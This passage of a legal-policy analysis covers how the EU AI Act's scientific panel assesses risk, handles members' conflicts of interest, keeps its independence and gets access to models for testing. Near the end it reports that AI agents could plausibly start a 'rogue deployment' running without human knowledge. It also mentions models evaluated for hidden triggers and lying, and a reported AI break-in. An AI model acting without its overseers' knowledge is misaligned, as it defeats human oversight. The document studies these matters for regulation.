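The AI Office evaluates the alert, may test the model, negotiates with the provider and helps the Commission decide on a measure. It therefore works on both risk assessment and risk management, which EU food law keeps apart. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 178/2002* (2002) defines risk management as a process "distinct from risk assessment" and requires risk assessment to be independent, objective and transparent.

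Policy may bias the science. An official who has spent six months negotiating a settlement with a company may not want to hear that its safeguards don't work. Another who has publicly threatened a recall may be too ready to believe a test that justifies it. This can weaken the assessment even if both officials are honest.

The courts do not insist on separate institutions, though. In *Alpharma*, the Court said that setting the acceptable level of risk and assessing the risk scientifically were complementary tasks that "may overlap" but that authorities must not confuse (paragraph 162). SCAN was attached to the Commission, which took responsibility for the risk assessments it requested from the committee (paragraph 196). SCAN's advice counted because independent scientists wrote it, explained it and had it published.

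The Commission could similarly ask independent experts to write down how likely and how serious an AI harm is, and have officials explain in a separate document why they find that risk unacceptable. If both steps appear only in a single internal memo from the AI Office, a judge will find it hard to tell the scientific findings from the officials' decision about what risk is acceptable.

The panel's rapporteur, a scientist, could also blur the line between science and policy by advising on "the adoption of the measures". Some of that advice is still science. In the cyberattack example, the rapporteur could estimate how many of the added break-ins would be prevented if the company restricted the model to vetted security firms. The Commission would have to decide whether Europeans should accept the rest.

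### What food and chemicals law require

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) has a much clearer scientific mandate. It must issue an opinion when the Commission requests one on a matter within its remit, or when other EU legislation requires that EFSA be consulted. Panels of independent scientists write these opinions, and EFSA publishes them with any minority views. According to EUFIC, EFSA assesses the potential harm, while the Commission, the member states and the European Parliament decide whether to regulate.

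EU food law also treats warnings and opinions as different things, with separate articles for scientific opinions (29), emerging risks (34) and the rapid alert system (35). If EFSA suspects a serious emerging risk, it must first seek more information from member states, other EU agencies and the Commission. This procedure is the closest thing in food law to a qualified alert, and it is clearly distinct from an EFSA opinion. The AI Act provides for qualified alerts but has no equivalent of a mandatory scientific opinion.

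The European Chemicals Agency's Committee for Risk Assessment also has specific deadlines. When a member state or the agency proposes restricting a substance under REACH, the EU's main chemicals law, the committee has nine months to give an opinion on whether the restriction would reduce the risk. A second committee examines the social and economic effects. If the Commission's draft departs from their opinions, the Commission must attach a detailed explanation.

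The committee does not always assess risk in full. When it advised on classifying titanium dioxide as a suspected carcinogen, it assessed the hazard but not how much of the powder people inhale. Classification under EU chemicals law depends on what harm a substance can cause, and exposure matters later, when authorities consider restricting it. Designating a model as having systemic risk is a little like classifying a chemical, although the number of users can also count, while withdrawing a model is more like banning a chemical. The Commission could therefore reasonably designate a model based on a fairly short alert and its own check of the legal criteria, and still need all four stages before a withdrawal.

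The comparison is somewhat unfair to the AI panel. Companies must submit safety studies to get a pesticide or food additive approved for sale, so EFSA's experts have studies to critique from the start, whereas the panel may have to start from a blog post. The chemicals procedure would also be too slow for AI models. Classifying titanium dioxide took about three years, and an AI company would have replaced its model several times in that period.

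But the panel could copy the useful part without new legislation. The European Commission's Panel Regulation lets it add "more specific procedures" for alerts to its rules of procedure if the secretariat agrees. The panel could require every alert on the risk ground to have a heading for each of the four stages, and accept "unknown" as an entry. Members may also start other panel tasks on their own initiative, so a short alert in February could lead to a full opinion in May. It would be convenient to settle this while the panel decides the scope of its first work on cyber risk and model evaluations, which it was still doing at its meeting on 23 November 2026.

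## How independent and open is the panel's advice?

The panel's members are probably independent enough of AI companies for a court to accept most of their advice, but the rules leave gaps that a provider could exploit if a member had worked on a rival's models. The members depend much more on the Commission, which chooses them, runs their secretariat and decides whether to renew their terms. Anyone can look up the members' names and declared interests, but the public has no clear right to read a qualified alert.

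### Jobs, contracts and shares

Article 10 of the European Commission's Panel Regulation requires members to be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. Throughout their term they may be "neither an employee nor in a contractual relationship with such a provider", and the sentence ends with "which could affect their independence, impartiality and objectivity". Those last words could explain why the Regulation bans every job and contract, or they could limit the ban to those that might influence a member.

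The Commission left these words out when it recruited the members. Its *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) bans any contract with a provider from the day a person applies. Taken literally, that would exclude anyone who pays for ChatGPT, because a subscription is a contract with OpenAI, as well as former employees whose confidentiality agreements with an AI company are still in force.

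The Commission is very unlikely to have meant to exclude ChatGPT's customers, so it makes more sense to apply the ban only to contracts that might influence a member. That would rule out consultancies but allow chatbot subscriptions. Free computing time for a member's research is harder to judge, because it could be worth more than a consultant's fee but come with no obligations. The AI Office checks members for conflicts of interest, so it will usually decide such cases.

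Article 10 has no rule on past or future jobs. A researcher could leave a developer in May and join the panel in June, or leave the panel and join a developer the following week. The article also doesn't forbid members to own shares in AI companies, and it doesn't address where their employers get their money. If a developer pays an institute to test its models, the developer's contract is with the institute, not its staff.

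Members must declare many of these ties, however. The form attached to the call asks about:

- jobs, consultancies and unpaid posts in the past five years;
- decision-making roles and voting seats on scientific advisory bodies in the same period;
- research support, including support in kind, that the member or the member's research institution received in the same period;
- current investments of more than €10,000 in one company, or with at least 5% of its votes;
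- patents and other intellectual property that the panel's work might affect;
- expert testimony, and posts in which the member defended an opinion on AI;
- relevant interests of parents, children, and a spouse or registered partner.

The form has some gaps. Someone with €9,000 in each of five technology companies could leave all €45,000 out of the section on investments, and siblings and unregistered partners do not count as close family. But the last question covers anything else that could be seen as undermining the member's independence, which would include a partner's job at a large AI company. The AI Office also searches public information, such as applicants' publications, for possible conflicts.

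Commission officials decide whether an interest that an applicant declares is a conflict. Conflicts include any interest that people could reasonably perceive as compromising. If officials find one, they can reject the applicant or appoint them with restrictions. A restricted member may have to stay out of certain meetings, leave drafting an opinion to others, or abstain from some votes.

These abstentions make it harder to send alerts about companies that fund more research, because the Regulation requires 31 votes even when some members cannot vote. If a large developer funded the departments of 12 members and all 12 had to abstain, 31 of the remaining 48 members (65%) would have to agree to an alert about its models.

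### Who the members are

Most members work in academia, according to the European Commission, and the rest work in civil society, independent research or organisations linked to the public sector. The Regulation allows no more than three members from any one European country and reserves at least four-fifths of the seats for nationals of the European Economic Area. All 27 member states have at least one national on the panel. Eleven members come from outside the area, including two Americans and one Chinese researcher.

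Some panel members share an academic affiliation. ELLIS (2026), a European network of machine-learning researchers, counts ten of its affiliates on the panel, or one member in six. The University of Cambridge reports that three members belong to its Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence and that two more used to. The Regulation limits the number of members by nationality but not by employer, and the three current Cambridge members are Irish, Italian and Spanish. These five may find it easier to agree because they know each other well, although having worked together is not a conflict of interest.

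Several members have also worked at organisations that test models for AI companies, and at least two used to work at OpenAI. They are among the most useful experts the Commission could have appointed, because few outsiders have seen how developers test a model before release. But providers are also more likely to dispute their impartiality than that of other members.

An academic post does not guarantee independence from industry. In September 2024, before the European Commission had adopted the rules for the panel, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) warned the Commission that AI companies had spent years funding think tanks and university research to influence regulators. ICCL's *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024) argued that conflicts of interest cannot be managed and that the Commission must eliminate them. It also predicted that providers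 would successfully challenge decisions if the panel was not impartial.

The AI Act is less strict. According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the AI Office must "actively manage and prevent" potential conflicts of interest, so the legislators evidently expected some members to have them. ICCL thought the Commission could avoid the problem because public money already funds many of Europe's best academics. It suggested that the Commission place experts with conflicts on the Advisory Forum instead.

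ICCL is right about the legal risk, but its solution would limit the panel's expertise. Publicly funded academics could fill a panel, but few have tested an unreleased model from a leading developer, and those who have usually needed the developer's permission. A workable compromise would be to apply ICCL's strict standard to the few people who draft an alert or lead a task, and to manage everyone else's conflicts of interest.

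Indirect funding can also cause problems. In September 2026 the United Nations acknowledged "conflicts" of interest on its own AI panel, after Byline Times (2026) reported on the panel's close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Article 10 would not cover such ties, because a donor that invests in an AI company is not itself a provider. However, the EU's declaration form covers research support from any body "with an interest in the field", so most such donors should be disclosed.

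The Commission is less strict with some of its other advisers. Four days after the panel's appointment, Haeck (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen’s AI pick triggers conflict-of-interest criticism* that critics had objected when the Commission's president chose the chair of Siemens to advise on industrial uses of AI. He could not easily have joined the scientific panel, because Siemens sells AI systems.

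### Two rulings on medicines experts

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) has dealt with similar disputes for years. Its scientific committee advises the Commission on whether to approve new drugs. Many of the doctors who know most about a drug have worked with the companies that make such drugs. Two disputes about these experts reached the Court of Justice, both over drugs the Commission had refused to approve.

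In July 2018, the Commission refused to approve Aplidin, Pharma Mar's medicine for a rare disease, after a negative opinion from the committee. The General Court sided with the company because some of the experts worked at a university hospital, which it treated as a pharmaceutical company. Germany and Estonia appealed and won. The Court of Justice held that the General Court had been wrong to equate these experts with a drug company's employees (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The Court of Justice sets aside the assessment*, 2023). The law firm Baker McKenzie (2023) explains that the hospital's small medicine-making unit did not automatically make the whole hospital a pharmaceutical company.

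*Pharma Mar* (C-6/21 P and C-16/21 P) should reassure the panel's academics. Under the AI Act, a university can become a provider by putting an AI system into service under its own name, even free of charge. If a professor on the panel works at a university that built a chatbot for its students, a company could argue that the professor is employed by a provider and should not be on the panel. After *Pharma Mar*, a court would probably ask what the professor had to do with the chatbot.

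In *D & A Pharma* (C-291/22 P), the company wanted to sell Hopveus, a treatment for alcohol dependence, and asked for a re-examination after the committee's negative opinion. The Commission still refused approval. The dispute was partly about experts' work for industry as researchers, consultants or strategic advisers on rival products, according to the headnotes in *CJEU Case C-291/22 P / Judgment*, an entry in the EU fundamental rights agency's database. The General Court dismissed the company's case in 2022, but in March 2024 the Court of Justice set that judgment aside and annulled the refusal.

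In *D & A Pharma*, the Court of Justice relied on the right to good administration in Article 41 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights, which includes a right to impartial treatment. Impartiality in EU law can be subjective, meaning that the people involved have no personal prejudice, or objective, meaning that the procedure gives outsiders no legitimate reason to suspect any. The case concerned objective impartiality. According to Baker McKenzie (2024), a conflict arising merely from one member's overlapping roles is enough to compromise the whole committee, however well that member behaves. The same is true if the person with the conflict belongs to an expert group that the committee consults.

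The company also did not have to prove that anyone was biased. The agency must make sure its experts have no conflict of interest and cannot shift that burden to the applicant, according to Walder Wyss' *European Court of Justice, Decision C-291/22 P of 14 March 2024* (2024).

EMA had consulted neurologists and other experts about the Alzheimer's drug Leqembi on 11 March 2024, three days before the judgment. Because of the judgment, it had annulled their advice by 22 March and decided to hold another meeting, as Citeline's *Leqembi’s EU Approval Process Delayed Over Advisory Group COI Considerations* reports.

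According to an analysis on Lexis+, the ruling is likely to cause particular difficulty for rare diseases, because there are few qualified experts and most of them inevitably work with industry. Testing frontier AI models has the same problem, because only a handful of companies make them, and most people who have studied the models closely before release did so as employees, contractors or guests of one of those companies.

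### When a provider objects to a member

Suppose the panel sends an alert about a model from company A. The member who led the drafting works for a testing institute that earns a third of its income from A's competitor, company B, and she has tested B's models herself. She has no personal contract with B, so she satisfies Article 10.

Company A would rely on *D & A Pharma*, since the member has worked on a rival product and A would not have to prove that she was biased. Under *Pharma Mar*, her employer's contract would not automatically make her an employee of B, but her own work on B's models gives outsiders a reason to doubt her impartiality. A court could well agree with A. A challenge to a professor whose university received money from B for an unrelated project in another department would be much less likely to succeed.

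If one member's conflict can compromise a committee, A does not have to show that she changed the result, so pointing out that she cast only one of 34 votes in favour of the alert might not help the Commission. The Commission could better argue that the alert itself decided nothing, because the Commission can act against a model without one, whereas in both medicines cases the law required the committee's opinion before the Commission could decide. If testers with no links to either company then confirmed the danger, her role in the alert would probably matter little. A's case would be much stronger if she had also been the rapporteur who advised the Commission on the measure.

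A company might also object to a member because of their opinions. Many researchers on a panel like this have warned publicly about advanced AI, and the declaration form covers posts in which they defended such views. But a general belief that powerful models are dangerous is a scientific opinion, and excluding everyone who holds it would rule out many of these researchers. The company would have a stronger objection if a member had demanded a ban on its model before seeing any evidence about the model.

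Courts are much less likely to hear about bias in a company's favour, which was ICCL's main worry. If members with ties to a company persuaded their colleagues not to issue an alert about it, the company would have no reason to complain, and campaign groups rarely have the right to sue. Litigation will therefore push the Commission to exclude experts who might be too hard on a company, but rarely those who might be too soft. Only the AI Office's own checks, and outsiders who read the declarations, guard against bias in a company's favour.

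### Independence from the Commission

The AI Act forbids panel members to seek or take instructions from anyone, including the Commission. But the Commission controls most of what the panel needs to work.

| Matter | The panel's part | The Commission's part |
|---|---|---|
| Members | None | Selects them after an open call |
| Renewal after two years | None | Decides |
| Chair and vice-chair | Recommends them by majority | Appoints them |
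| Rapporteurs and contributors | Its chair has a say | Appoints them |
| Rules of procedure | Adopts them by majority | Proposes them and must agree to them |
| Hearings | Its chair asks for them | Organises them through the secretariat |
| Conflicts of interest | Members declare their interests | Decides what counts as a conflict |
| Dismissal | None | Decides, on limited grounds |
| Sending an alert | Decides by majority | None |

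The panel's members have nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. The Commission does not have to follow their recommendation, although rejecting it would be embarrassing.

The Commission's control over rapporteurs may matter more. Members can start work on an alert whenever they like, but only an officially appointed rapporteur can ask for a provider's documents. Under the Regulation, the Commission "may" appoint one, so if members began an alert that the AI Office disliked, none of them might have the right to request documents.

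Under Articles 4, 10 and 13 of the Regulation, the Commission can dismiss members only for breaking the rules on independence, declarations or confidentiality, so it cannot dismiss them simply for disagreeing with it. The call for applications also allows the Commission to dismiss members who can no longer contribute "effectively to the group's deliberations". This ground is vaguer and does not appear in the Regulation, and a member dismissed on it alone would have a good case in court.

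There are less visible ways to put pressure on members. All 60 terms end in 2028, and the Regulation has no criteria for deciding whose to renew. The AI Office also judges conflicts of interest. If it ordered a critical member to abstain from a vote on an alert, the abstention would have the same effect as a vote against the alert, and the Regulation provides no appeal.

None of this is likely to make the panel's advice inadmissible in court. SCAN, the feed committee in *Pfizer*, was also attached to the Commission, and the Court had no doubt that its opinion was independent. Members of the AI panel serve in a personal capacity. Most have academic jobs that don't depend on the Commission's opinion of them, and their panel seats are largely unpaid, so losing a seat would not be much of a threat.

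The dependence is a bigger problem for alerts, because an alert is most useful when the AI Office has missed something or does not want to act. At the panel's meeting on 23 November 2026, the AI Office presented the priorities on which it wanted scientific input. It also invited members to propose their own topics "for discussion with the AI Office", according to the European Commission. Advisory committees normally work this way, but a panel that spends most of its limited time on the AI Office's priorities will have less left for finding what the AI Office has overlooked.

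### Stricter rules elsewhere

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) keeps its experts further from the Commission than the AI panel is, because it is a separate agency that appoints its own panels and supports them with its own staff. Its disclosure rules are much like the AI panel's. According to EFSA's *External experts* page, experts must submit detailed declarations of interests and update them regularly, and the agency publishes them.

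It has also set fixed limits that the AI panel lacks. Its 2017 independence policy introduced a two-year cooling-off period for several kinds of past work for industry, and generally capped private funding at 25% of an expert's research budget. These rules are crude, since an expert with 26% private funding is hardly more biased than one with 24%. But everyone can check them, and they leave officials less room to make exceptions for people they like.

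Fixed limits have not ended the arguments. Testbiotech, which campaigns for tighter regulation of genetic engineering, complains in *Conflicts of interest taint the independence of EFSA* that developers and supporters of genetically engineered plants have gained considerable influence over the authority's assessments of those plants. It also accused the authority's outgoing director of turning it into a service provider for both industry and the Commission. Evidently, a separate agency can be accused of serving industry and the Commission, just as a panel inside the Commission can.

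The AI Office is developing a more detailed test, but for external evaluators rather than the panel. Providers of models with systemic risk are supposed to involve these evaluators in testing their models, and the AI Office wants to score the evaluators on their qualifications and independence. It presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations at an online workshop on 15 July 2026. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, which introduces the workshop report, an evaluator should be free from the provider's managerial, financial and operational influence. The participants suggested how to score financial and management independence and raised some concerns. They had an interest in how evaluators are scored, since the AI Office chose them for their experience in evaluating models and may later score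 them.

Article 10 addresses only whether a member has a job or contract with a provider. A score for financial independence could distinguish between an institute that gets 5% of its income from a developer and one that gets 80%. An institute could score poorly while one of its researchers was on the panel drafting alerts. The AI Office has described its views on the scoring as provisional, so it can still apply the same standard to the panel. The simplest way would be to ask members what share of their employer's income comes from AI companies.

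### What the public can see

Article 12 of the Panel Regulation requires the secretariat to publish information "without undue delay", including the members' names, CVs and declarations, the panel's rules of procedure, and the conclusions of its hearings. The secretariat must also publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, unless this would disclose confidential business information, trade secrets or "strategic interests of the Union".

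In early November 2026, five months after the appointments, the panel's page on the Commission's website had the members' names, biographies and declarations, and a single sentence on the topics of the October meeting. It did not mention any rules of procedure or opinions.

Qualified alerts are not on the list in Article 12, so the secretariat could probably keep one secret without breaking that article. The Commission's call for applications also seems to treat alerts as separate from recommendations and opinions, since it refers to "recommendations, opinions or qualified alerts". One could still argue that Article 12 covers alerts, because it covers opinions "provided in the fulfilment of" the panel's tasks, and the AI Act includes alerting the AI Office among those tasks.

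An alert can reasonably stay secret at first, because the accusation may be wrong and criminals might learn from the evidence how to misuse the model. Both reasons weaken once the AI Office has made its decision and the dangerous details can be removed. If the Commission then relied on the alert to restrict the model, keeping the alert secret would become a legal problem, because the Court held in *Pfizer* that an unpublished scientific analysis was not transparent. Publishing a redacted version would probably avoid this problem.

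Journalists and campaigners could also request a copy of an alert under the EU's law on access to documents, Regulation 1049/2001. The Commission may refuse if disclosure would harm a company's commercial interests or an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. It would almost certainly refuse while it was investigating the provider. It would find it harder to refuse a request for an alert it had closed without action, and such a request may be the only way for the public to learn that the alert existed.

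A hearing could accidentally reveal an alert, because the secretariat must publish who took part and what they concluded even if the alert stays secret. If three bioweapons experts questioned researchers about a particular model, for example, readers could easily infer that the alert concerned that model's bioweapons risk. Members who want to protect a provider's reputation, or avoid warning it, may therefore decide not to hold a hearing.

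The rules on opinions allow more openness, but the secretariat has a lot of discretion. The Regulation does not define "strategic interests of the Union", and the AI Office, whose work an opinion might criticise, is one of the two bodies that decide what to withhold. Unlike SCAN's rules, Article 12 does not require the panel to publish its votes or members' dissenting views. The panel could add this requirement to its rules of procedure if the secretariat agreed.

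Even the declarations of interests are only partly open. The Commission takes technical steps to keep them out of search results and publishes each one only while the expert who made it is on the panel. Under its privacy statement, it keeps the data only for the panel's term of office. The court case over titanium dioxide ended almost six years after the Commission's decision, so a company that wants to question an expert's impartiality has reason to save a copy of the declaration early.

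Members cannot fill many of these gaps. Article 13 forbids them to reveal confidential information from their work on the panel, and the Commission can dismiss those who do. Their duty of secrecy continues after they leave. If the AI Office closed an alert that rested on a provider's internal documents, the members who wrote the alert could not publish that evidence. They could still speak publicly about what they had learned from published research.

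## What can the panel see of a model?

The scientific panel has no right to see more of a model than the public can. Its members can read what the provider publishes, study outside research and try the released product, but they cannot order a company to hand over a document or open a model for testing. Only the Commission can do that. It can request documents on the panel's behalf, and three members may then read them. It can also appoint individual members to test a model. Most alerts will therefore rest on public evidence, and any confidential evidence will come later.

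### Asking for a provider's documents

Article 91(3) of the AI Act says the Commission "may" request information from a provider for the panel, where the panel needs it for its tasks and the request is proportionate. The European Commission's text refers to the tasks in Article 68(2), which is actually about members' qualifications. The European Commission's Panel Regulation cites the right paragraph, Article 68(3), and sets out the procedure in Articles 15 to 17:

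1. The rapporteur for a task gets the approval of at least a third of the members, or 20 of 60.
2. The rapporteur sends the AI Office a request that states its purpose. It must show that a refusal would prevent the rapporteur from doing the task, and that it asks for no more than the task requires.
3. The AI Office has two weeks to decide whether the request is necessary and proportionate, taking trade secrets into account. As with alerts, the request is incomplete while the Office waits for more information.
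4. If the Office agrees, it may prepare a decision for the Commission, which sends the request to the provider.
5. The rapporteur promises in writing to use the information only for the stated purpose, and describes how the team will keep it confidential. The Office can still refuse access if it foresees a security problem.
6. The rapporteur and two contributors get access for a limited time, which the Office can extend.

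The proof in step 2 is awkward because the rapporteur has to know roughly what a document contains to show that a task will fail without it. This is manageable for the technical documentation that the Act requires every provider to keep, but much harder for internal test logs that outsiders may not know exist.

The low standard for alerts makes this worse. The panel needs only "reason to suspect" a risk, so the AI Office could reply that members can send their alert without the documents. That reply becomes stronger as the public evidence improves. The rapporteur could answer that the task is to write a well-reasoned alert, but could more easily justify a request for documents to support a full scientific opinion.

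The procedure is also slow, because the two-week limit covers only the AI Office's decision. In the earlier example, four members began drafting an alert on 11 January 2027 and the panel voted on 1 February. Even if they had requested the company's documents on the first day, the documents would have arrived around 22 February, three weeks after the vote, assuming the Office took its full two weeks and the company then took four weeks to reply.

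Panel members have no procedure for demanding documents that the AI Office holds. The Office can probably share these with members working on a task for it, since the Regulation provides for members handling confidential information, but the Office decides whether to do so.

### Voting on evidence that few have read

An alert needs 31 votes, but only three members can read the documents a provider has supplied through this procedure, so at least 28 of the votes must come from members who have not seen them.

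The three readers may not be able to tell the rest of the panel much about what they read. Their duty of confidentiality may not cover conversations within the panel, but restricting access to three people would achieve little if they could then tell the others everything. They could presumably say that they had read the documents and thought an alert was justified, but probably not that the model had broken into 12 of 20 well-defended networks in the company's own tests.

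The other members would have to decide how much to trust the three. Some would reasonably abstain, which counts against the alert. An alert based on strong confidential evidence could therefore get fewer votes than one based on weaker evidence from a published paper that all 60 members can check. If the Commission later cited the majority as a sign of expert agreement, the provider would reply that most of the experts had not read the evidence.

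The alert can include the confidential material because it goes to the AI Office, which already has that material. But most panel members would then vote on a text with passages missing.

The European Commission's 2026 rules on evaluations and fines solve a similar problem in proceedings for fining providers. The Commission can require a company to supply a non-confidential version of a document, with a short description of each passage removed. The Panel Regulation has no such rule, but a rapporteur could ask for a non-confidential version in the original request. All 60 members could then at least read that the model had succeeded against most of the networks.

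### Alerts without a rapporteur

Members who start an alert themselves may have no rapporteur to ask for documents, because the Commission does not have to appoint one. The Panel Regulation is also inconsistent about who makes the appointment. Article 7 requires the Commission to consult the chair when it appoints a rapporteur, but Article 15 refers to a rapporteur appointed by the secretariat, and the preamble refers to one appointed by the chair and secretariat together.

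If the Commission refused to appoint a rapporteur, the members would have a decent legal argument that the panel could still ask for information. Article 91(3) of the Act gives that right to "the scientific panel" without mentioning rapporteurs, and an implementing regulation should not take away what the Act grants. The Regulation's preamble also describes the request procedure as a way to empower the panel to perform its tasks, which include alerts.

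The panel could avoid the argument through its rules of procedure, which must cover how members carry out their tasks. For example, the rules could require the chair to ask the Commission for a rapporteur whenever three members start an alert. The secretariat would have to agree to this rule, and it could not force the Commission to grant the request.

Members without a rapporteur can still gather evidence themselves, as Article 90 expressly allows. They can test the released model, talk to researchers who have studied it, or ask the company. An answer might clear up a misunderstanding, but the company would also learn from the question that an alert was coming.

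### Testing a model for the Commission

Panel members can see far more of a model if the Commission appoints them to evaluate it. Under Article 92, the Commission may request access to the model through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let software query it and receive its answers, or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

Under the more specific 2026 rules, the Commission can ask for a model's weights, the billions of numbers set in training that determine how the model behaves. It can also ask for access to the computers that host the model, and for the ability to inspect and change the model's internal state during a test. It can have every level of access that the company's employees have. The company must also remove technical limits that would seriously hinder the evaluation.

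The Commission can require the company to switch off the logs that record what the testers do. Otherwise, the company could read the test questions, work out what the Commission suspected, and train its next version to pass. But logs also help a company notice theft, so the Commission may require it to switch them off only as far as necessary to protect the evaluation.

The Commission must consider any contracts testers have had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months, which is further back than the rules for panel members go. It must also check that testers have, or can use, proper information security arrangements. A university professor working alone might not have arrangements secure enough for model weights, and would probably have to work on the Commission's or the company's premises.

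A panel member who tests a model does so for the Commission, and neither regulation requires the Commission to give the panel the results. The member has to keep the results confidential and may have to give up a related panel task to avoid a conflict of interest. The panel member who knows most about a model could therefore be unable to help write an alert about it.

This route is also of little use for preparing an alert, because the AI Office decides whether to evaluate a model, and the panel's alert is supposed to be one of the reasons for doing so. The panel therefore has to form its suspicion without the inside access that an evaluation would provide.

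It is too early to say how well compulsory access will work, but voluntary access has varied a lot. According to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was able to test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release in September 2026. It got access to Anthropic's Mythos five months after the company first announced the model's hacking abilities. Neither Anthropic nor the Commission disclosed which configuration ENISA received, and a version with stronger safeguards could produce quite different results.

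### What each kind of access can show

Researchers call access "black-box" if testers can only send a model queries and read its answers. "Grey-box" access adds some signals from inside the model, and "white-box" access exposes everything inside it, including the weights. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds "outside-the-box" access, which covers material such as training data, source code, logs and company documents.

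In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that auditors need more than the ability to query a model. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, including Casper, give a more detailed account in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), which sets out what testers gain at each level of access. The table applies these distinctions to the panel.

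| Evidence | Which members can get it | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public documents | All | What the company and outside researchers have reported | Results the company left out |
| Queries to the released model | All, if the model is on general sale | What the model does for an ordinary customer | What it could do without its safeguards |
| Queries to a version without safeguards | Members appointed as testers | Abilities that refusals and filters hide | Rare behaviour and hidden triggers |
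| Internal signals and weights | Members appointed as testers | Abilities and behaviour that ordinary queries do not bring out | Who will use the model, and for what |
| Training and testing records | A rapporteur and two contributors, or members appointed as testers | What the model learned from, and how well the company tested it | Whatever the company never wrote down |

Queries to a released model can easily mislead. If the model refuses to attack a network, a tester cannot tell whether it could have done so, and a customer with a clever prompt may later get round the refusal. Providers also limit how many queries a customer can send, which Charnock and colleagues say may prevent statistically significant results. The 20-network test in the earlier cyberattack example was too small to give a precise success rate, and a tester with an ordinary account might be unable to run a much bigger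 one. Some models are not on general sale. Mythos 5 never was, so most panel members could not have tried it.

A "helpful-only" version, which the company has not trained to refuse harmful requests, removes much of this doubt. Testers can learn more if they can also switch off the filters on questions and answers and read the model's raw reasoning, the text it generates while working on a problem. If the reasoning contains a workable attack that the final answer leaves out, the model can clearly devise one.

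Grey-box access helps testers assess rare behaviour. If a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in every 10,000 attempts, a tester who asks 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. With access to the model's internal probabilities, the tester can calculate how likely that answer is without waiting for it to appear. Grey-box testers can also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further, to see whether this brings out a dangerous skill. That is especially important for models that customers can fine-tune themselves.

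White-box testers can also alter the model's internal workings. Charnock and colleagues cite research in which such methods uncovered dangerous abilities that testers had missed when they studied only the model's answers to questions. Testers can also look for internal patterns associated with lying.

A company's records can show how much of the training data concerned dangerous subjects, how much of that material the filters missed, and whether the company reported only the tests it ran with safeguards switched on. Charnock and colleagues argue that such records would help testers find blind spots and check a company's claims. This is plausible, but they infer it from what the records contain. An experiment comparing testers with and without the records would be more convincing.

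METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risks of automated AI research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal test suites. METR also saw a draft of an internal review and got answers to more than two dozen questions. A panel member with only the published report would have had to take much of it on trust.

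Even complete records may not explain a company's choices. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, points out that developers decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing, and that nobody makes them disclose that these are choices. She proposes a public taxonomy of such choices. Until one exists, a rapporteur has to think to ask why a company stopped testing.

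Testers also need time. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which companies sign voluntarily, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most outside evaluations. Charnock and colleagues report that outside testers had only about a week with two of Anthropic's models in 2025. They say that testers given a few weeks or less can often find only obvious weaknesses, because they have no time to design new tests or repeat failed ones.

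### The case for keeping access narrow

A company has good reasons not to want 60 outside experts reading its files. Training methods and data are valuable, and rivals could copy them. Even grey-box access can reveal secrets, because a skilled tester can work out details of a model's design from its output probabilities. An expert who visits several companies may carry ideas between them without meaning to.

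The danger to the public is more serious. A version of a model without safeguards could help a malicious tester plan a cyberattack, and a test report on biological weapons may name pathogens or describe ways around the filters. Most panel members work at universities, which are rarely as well protected as a leading AI company. Spies would have an obvious interest in any members who had the documents, and three readers are much easier to vet and protect than 60.

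Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage these risks with safeguards that other industries already use. Testers can work through an API while the weights stay on the company's servers, or read documents on site. Companies can give testers temporary accounts and record which files they open. These precautions take staff time, and the researchers admit that a company may not have people with the right experience.

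There is a very strong case for keeping model weights and instructions for making weapons secret, but a much weaker one for the number of networks a model broke into. The Panel Regulation applies the same three-reader limit to everything it covers, whether a list of pathogens or a table of success rates. A supervised reading room in Brussels, open to any panel member who intended to vote, would let more members see the less dangerous documents without sending copies to 60 universities.

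### Models that stay inside the company

Companies often use their best models themselves before selling them. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its release. Anthropic's staff also used Claude Opus 4.7 substantially before customers could. Some models may never go on sale. The greatest worry is that companies will use their internal models to build still more capable ones, with less and less human checking.

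Pistillo treats it as an open question whether the AI Act covers such models. A company arguing that it does not would rely on two passages. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Under Recital 97 of the preamble, the duties for models should not apply to a provider's purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

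There are good arguments that the Act covers some models used only inside a company. A model that writes a company's code every day is arguably past the prototype stage, and if that code goes into a product, the internal use may well be essential to serving customers. If the model breaks into someone else's computers, it clearly affects people outside the company. But the Act generally exempts testing before release. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cites the New York Times as reporting that this exemption left it unclear how the Act applies to OpenAI's July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face.

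The Commission can demand documents and access only for models that the Act covers. If an internal model falls outside the Act, a rapporteur cannot get its test results and no panel member can test it for the Commission. The panel would depend on what the company published, perhaps months later, or on a leak. The AI Office has a channel for whistleblowers, but the panel has none, and an employee is unlikely to want to speak at a hearing, because the secretariat must name the participants.

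METR has had more access to models than the panel could get. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). They also shared a good deal of private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR concluded that the companies' AI agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but it did not think they could make one very hard to shut down.

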